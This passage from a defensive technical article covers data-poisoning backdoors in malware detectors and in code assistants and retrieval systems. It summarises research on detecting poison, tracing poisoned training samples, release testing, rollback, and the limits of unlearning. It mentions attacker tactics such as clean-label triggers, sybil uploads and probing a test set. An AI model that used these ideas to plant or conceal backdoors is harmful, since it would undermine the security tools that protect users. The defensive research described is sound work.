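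In both constructions the attacker controls the training or its random numbers, but someone who uploads files to a malware repository controls neither. The proofs therefore don't show that ordinary poisoning can be undetectable in this sense. The 2022 paper suggests that it probably can't, because spectral filters can find poison. That seems too optimistic in practice, since those filters missed a lot of poison in malware tests, but these failures don't prove that no efficient test could find it.

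*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) gives a more precise limit on what poisoning can hide. It considers attacks in which information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the trigger rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

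In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text. Neither did better than chance when the trigger rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This would help a company that had already captured malware carrying the trigger, but it can't reveal an unknown backdoor, because the defender needs examples of the trigger to learn from. The proof also excludes poison whose features the attacker has chosen to suit a secret trigger, so it may not cover clean-label attacks on malware detectors.

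### Reducing harm without finding the backdoor

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain little, because the user rarely asks for that sum directly.

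A similar method can neutralise a backdoor if the true labels follow a simple enough pattern, such as one close to a linear function of the features. The defender queries the model on random but related inputs and works out the answer from its outputs. The method needs no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but the paper also shows that no such method can work for every distribution of data.

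Malware detection may not have the necessary structure, because nobody has shown that maliciousness is close to a simple function of the thousands of features in a Windows program. Even if it does, the guarantee is only that the corrected model will be accurate on average and give nearly the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor. It could still misclassify a rare malware family.

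The 2022 paper considers other remedies. The customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier trained the model correctly. This would stop the second construction, but a model trained correctly on poisoned data would pass the same check. Further training doesn't reliably remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

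### Information from outside the training data

The two-worlds argument fails once the defender learns something that differs between the worlds. That information can come from verified labels, records of where files came from, or the behaviour of running files, but each source helps against different attacks.

| Attack | Verified labels | Records of origin | Running the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware labelled harmless | Expose the wrong labels | May link the files to a few uploaders | May reveal malicious behaviour before training |
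| Harmless files carrying a future trigger | Find nothing wrong | May link the files to a few uploaders | Finds nothing before training, but may expose the later malware |
| Backdoor planted by the model's supplier | Find nothing wrong with the data | Show who controlled the training | May expose the later malware |

Verified labels also avoid the limit that Kearns and Li proved, as long as the attacker can't influence them, but they have to include files from the family the attacker targets. If that family has 60 files in a training set of 600,000, a random check of 1,000 files has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Jagielski and Severi likewise suggest a varied, carefully labelled validation set, but note that the defender would need to know which groups an attacker might choose.

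Records of origin can help distinguish poison from rare legitimate data even when every file and label looks right. If all 60 programs came from new accounts and the supposed manufacturer has never heard of them, the company has good reason to leave them out. But an honest small developer may also have a new account, and an attacker can spread uploads over many accounts or compromise a trusted source.

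Running a file can reveal information missing from its static features. A driver tool and a piece of malware that look identical to the detector may behave very differently when run. But malware can stay inactive until it reaches a particular victim or date. If a second learned detector judges the behaviour, an attacker may be able to poison that detector too.

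## Testing a retrained detector before release and recovering from poisoning

Verified labels and records of origin help most if a company already has them when it suspects an attack. It can collect both as part of a fixed procedure for releasing each new version of its detector:

1. Record where every training sample came from.
2. Cap what any one source can contribute.
3. Train a candidate to replace the current detector.
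4. Compare the two on a trusted test set, one malware family at a time.
5. Run both on live data and examine the files on which they disagree.
6. Release the candidate, but keep older versions ready in case it has to be withdrawn.

### Recording sources and capping them

For each training file, the company should store a cryptographic hash, the source and uploader, the arrival date, every label the file has had, and the detector versions that trained on it. Without the list of versions, nobody can tell later which detectors a bad batch affected.

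CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announces guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the recommended practices include encryption, digital signatures and tracking where data came from. If a partner that supplies files signs each batch, the company can check that nobody has altered it since. But a signature doesn't help if the files were already poisoned when the partner signed them, and a signature on an upload from an unknown account shows only which account sent the file.

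*DebugLM* (2026) builds the record into a language model by training it to identify the dataset behind its output. It uses one tag per source because a tag for every training example would take too much computing. Those tags would be too coarse for a shared malware repository, where thousands of uploaders would have the same one. A malware-detection company is better off with an ordinary database that it can search by file.

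Caps on each user's influence are harder to get right. Bursztein suggested giving each further example from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's first file counts fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on. An honest partner's 10,000 files then count as only about 9.8, while an attacker's 10,000 files, spread evenly over 100 accounts, count as about 519. The rule hurts large honest contributors most, and an attacker can avoid much of its effect by buying accounts.

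The company can set higher caps for partners whose identity and past files it has checked, but these partners should still have a limit because higher caps make them more attractive to hack. The company can also count accounts that appear to belong together as one.

### What a test set can establish

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. To catch integrity attacks, testers need to score each malware family in this trusted set separately, because a classifier can stop detecting one family and still score well overall.

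If a detector misses a share p of a family's files, the chance that it catches all of n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 4.9%. So if the candidate catches all 300, the company can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of the family. In general, the upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

| Files tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
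|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Nearly half the malware families in *EMBER2024* have five files or fewer, so a test provides very little information about them. Collecting 300 examples from each of 100 larger families means verifying 30,000 files, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Each of the 100 results still has a 5% risk of error, so the company would need about 760 files from each family to be 95% confident about all 100 at once.

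The examples also have to be independent. Testing 300 variants made by one automatic tool may reveal little more than testing a single file. The limit also applies only to files drawn at random from the same mix as the test files, whereas an attacker picks a file that the detector misses. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the attacker aimed at individual programs. A detector could miss one such program every time and still catch 300 other members of its family.

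A test doesn't measure how the detector handles a malware family that is missing from the test set, or a trigger that none of the test files contains. If a backdoor lets through all malware with a certain trigger, even a million test files without that trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

### Comparing the candidate with the current detector

Both detectors examine the same test files, so the comparison depends only on the files where they disagree. Suppose that in one family the candidate misses eight files that the current detector catches, and catches one that the current detector misses. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that at least eight of nine go against the candidate is then

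(9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 2%

That result is a reason to investigate if the company tests only one family, but if it tests 200 families with nine disagreements each, about four will look this bad by chance. The company could retrain the candidate with a different random seed and give an analyst the families that do badly again.

The comparison fails if the current detector is already poisoned, because both versions may miss the same files. It can also fail against a slow attack. If detection of one family drops by a point with each monthly release, every drop may look like random variation, but after a year the loss is 12 points. The company should also set a minimum detection rate for each important family and compare the candidate with a version from a year earlier.

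### Keeping the test set current and secret

A test set gives increasingly misleading results if it isn't updated. A company that tested the frozen Android detectors from the *LAMDA* study only on apps from their training years would have missed their steep decline on later apps. Testers therefore need to add newly verified files every month and report results for old and new files separately.

Each addition to the test set gives an attacker a chance to corrupt it. If the company gets its test and training labels from the same antivirus products, one piece of mislabelled malware could enter both sets. A retrained detector that missed this malware would then score better than one that caught it. The company needs another way to verify the test labels, such as having an analyst examine the files and watch them run.

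The company also has to keep near-copies of the test files out of training. Otherwise the detector may recognise those files and still miss the rest of the family. But this withholds useful training data on the families it most wants to catch.

An attacker who knew the test set could try out poison on a stand-in detector and use only poison that leaves every test file correctly classified. They might get the files from an employee or a breach, or guess many of them if the company relies on public collections. They might also identify some by probing several releases in a row. If certain files are caught reliably but results on similar files vary between releases, the reliably caught files may be in the test set.

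To make probing harder, Bursztein advises limiting how often anyone can submit files, delaying feedback, and withholding confidence values and detailed error codes. The company can also draw a different random selection from a larger pool for each release.

A company's engineers can weaken the test by using it too often. If a bad detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the engineers keep retraining until one passes, the chance of a lucky pass within ten independent attempts is about 40%. The company could reduce this problem by reserving some test files for the final decision only.

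### Running both detectors side by side

A company can run what Bursztein calls a dark launch, in which the retrained detector classifies live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. The company can then compare those verdicts with the current detector's. It can instead let the retrained detector handle a small share of the traffic, or test it on past traffic. Live data can include malware families that nobody thought to put in the test set.

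The files that the current detector flags but the candidate passes are the ones to examine for an integrity attack. Many may be harmless programs that the current detector wrongly flags. Forty similar files from one source deserve more attention than 40 unrelated ones. A week without suspicious files is weak evidence that the candidate is safe, because an attacker can wait until after the release to send the malware.

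The trial also delays protection against new threats. If customers encounter 10,000 malicious files a day and the candidate would catch one percentage point more of them, a one-week trial means 700 additional misses.

The company can avoid most of that harm by blocking any file that either detector flags. The candidate's new detections then protect customers immediately, while the current detector continues to catch malware that the candidate may have learned to miss. The combined false positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates. This rule would also help an attacker who wants a harmless program blocked, so the company should first check the candidate on files verified as harmless.

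### Returning to an earlier version

When someone finds a suspicious miss, the company can immediately block that file with a signature, then run it through its stored detector versions. If every version up to March catches the file and every later one misses it, the poison may have entered the April training data, though an ordinary change in the data or the alarm threshold could produce the same pattern. If all the versions miss the file, either the poison is older than the archive or the file evades the detector without any poisoning.

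Suppose the company discovers the miss in August. Going back to July's version would leave the attack in place, and March's version is five months out of date. Earlier tests on Windows malware suggest that a detector can go a few months without retraining with a moderate drop in performance, so restoring the March version may be a reasonable temporary measure. It might contain a different backdoor, though, so the company should run the current release tests on it before relying on it.

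The company can't rely on the safe-state rule for anomaly detectors to trigger such a return, because the rule takes effect only when false positives rise, and a narrow attack on a malware classifier may never raise them.

Teams can return to an older version much faster if they have prepared. Bursztein recommends deciding in advance how to delay or halt processing and whom to call. The law firm Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) also advises companies to update their response plans.

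### Tracing a miss to the training data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the training samples behind a particular error. Given the missed file and the full training set, the method estimates how each training sample affects the final layer of a neural network. It then splits the samples into two groups by effect and adjusts a copy of the detector so that it largely forgets one group.

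If that group contained no poison, the copy should be at least as confident in the wrong answer as before. The test is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the missed file, y is the wrong label, F is the detector, F⁻ is the altered copy, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model gives y a high probability. If the condition holds, the method clears the group and splits the remaining samples again, continuing until it can't clear any more groups. In one test on images, the loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the copy forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

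Shan and colleagues tested the method on a clean-label backdoor in a detector trained on 600,000 files from EMBER. On average, 99.2% of the files it flagged were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of all the poisoned files in about 58 minutes. At these rates, if the attacker had planted 6,000 files, the method would find 5,892 of them and wrongly flag about 48 unpoisoned files.

By comparison, spectral signatures found 15.1% of the same poison, and only 2.1% of the files they flagged were poisoned. Much of the difference probably comes from the missed file, which is available to an investigator but not to a filter that runs before an attack.

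The same procedure can help distinguish poisoning from other causes of error. If forgetting either group changes the wrong verdict, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning didn't cause it. They tested this on files altered by four evasion methods and on ordinary errors, and attributed none of them to poisoning.

The malware result has important limits. The detector was a neural network, and the method relies on gradients, which decision trees don't provide. The trigger used 128 features, at least four times as many as the Windows backdoors described earlier, so it may have been easier to trace. Shan and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who knew about it and tried to defeat it, but these tests didn't include the malware backdoor. Most attempts weakened the attack itself, and in the detailed results, precision stayed above 94% as long as the attack still worked.

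An attacker might also craft an error that leads investigators to an innocent contributor. Shan and colleagues therefore say that assigning blame requires reliable records of where the data came from and confirmation by a person.

### Newer tracing methods

Some recent methods search for poisoned training examples by their content. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) traced insecure code written by a programming assistant back to the assistant's training examples. Their tool, CodeTracer, uses a language model to summarise the unsafe behaviour, retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and has a language model judge each one.

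In the main tests, most attacks planted 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples. Help Net Security reports that each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar, and that removing the identified files cut the attack's success to almost zero. It also cautions that the unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so the low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files included similar code.

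CodeTracer would need changes to trace a clean-label malware backdoor. It relies on poisoned code examples containing the same unsafe behaviour as the coding assistant's output. The poisoned files in a clean-label malware attack are harmless, so a search for malicious behaviour would find none of them. An investigator would have to look for unusual feature combinations shared by harmless training files and the malware that the detector missed. CodeTracer also examines only the 500 closest files by default, which is too few for an attack with 6,000 poisoned files.

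Recovery is simpler for a detector that looks up past cases, because deleting a false record takes effect without retraining. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a tool for finding poisoned texts in question-answering systems. The tool missed less than 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged less than 2.7% of the clean ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the participants responsible for an error in federated learning. Gao and colleagues note that such methods usually need gradient information stored during training, so an operator has to plan for this before an attack.

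### Why unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining

Once the company has identified the poisoned files, it can remove them and train again from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on those files.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a language model. Each method was given every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the original training compute, but none consistently matched retraining.

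A company that checks only whether overall accuracy has improved could wrongly conclude that it has removed an integrity attack. In one availability attack, poisoning 1.5% of the training images left the classifier 81.67% accurate. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised this to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% of a retrained model. But the same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even when accuracy was good.

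Standard tests of unlearning were also too lenient. They check whether a model still responds to the deleted samples as if it had trained on them, and most of the methods did well by that measure. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead added faint random noise to some training images and checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning. This revealed traces that the standard tests had missed.

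"Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks" suggests two reasons why unlearning methods fail to remove the effects of poison. Poison may change a model more than ordinary samples do, so undoing it takes more training than the budget allows. It may also change the model in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data can't reverse it. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations, but they don't prove that the same happens in large networks.

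Shan and colleagues also rely on approximate forgetting, but they only need to know whether forgetting a group makes the wrong answer more or less likely. It may therefore not matter if some of the group's influence remains.

*MUBox* (2025) also found that how well unlearning worked varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender knew every poisoned sample. The company has little reason to take this risk with a decision-tree detector that trains in minutes.

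### When some of the poison remains

Retraining is reliable only if the company has found enough of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, removing 80% of the manipulated samples and retraining did not undo the harm. In a set of 600,000 files, removing that share would leave 1,200 poisoned ones.

The poisoned samples that tracing misses may be less harmful than average. In a face recognition test, Shan and colleagues removed only the poisoned images their method had missed, and the attack's success rate fell by 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned images at random reduced it by 1.02%.

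Unlearning can do better than retraining when much of the poison is still unidentified. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parts of a network that matter much more for the known poison than for the other data. This can also reduce the effect of the remaining poison, because it may depend on the same parts. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that the method removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, report that their improved version removed 93.72% of the poison's effect, compared with 40.68% for retraining without the identified samples.

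These results don't contradict those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tested the original dampening method against different attacks. The results suggest trying both approaches when tracing is incomplete. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods generally perform much worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the poison.

Deleting data can activate an attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the model unlearns other samples that had been suppressing it. The company should therefore repeat the release tests on a repaired detector.

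### Checking whether the miss has disappeared

A single retraining run can be misleading because random variation alone may change the verdict on one file. The company should retrain several times without the suspect files, and several times without the same number of randomly chosen files. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses a similar comparison to separate the effect of removing particular samples from the effect of having less training data.

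| Without the suspect files | Without random files | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually caught | Usually missed | The suspect files contributed to the miss |
| Usually caught | Usually caught | The original miss was partly chance |
| Usually missed | Usually missed | Evasion, an ordinary error or remaining poison |

A few misses may remain even after all the poison is gone. In *TraceGuard*'s tests on models that match images with text, three attacks still succeeded 0.06% to 5.60% of the time after every poisoned example had been removed. The rate can be far higher for malware, because some triggers fool unpoisoned detectors nearly every time. The right comparison is therefore with a detector trained on clean data, if the company can obtain one.

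Even the first row of the table doesn't prove that anyone intended an attack. Suppose criminals write malware that imitates an honest developer's driver tool. Removing the tool's files from the training data may well make the detector catch the malware, but the detector may also start blocking the tool. The company should check the results on harmless files and contact the developer before treating the tool's files as poison. If they are genuine, it can keep them and add verified, correctly labelled samples of the malware.
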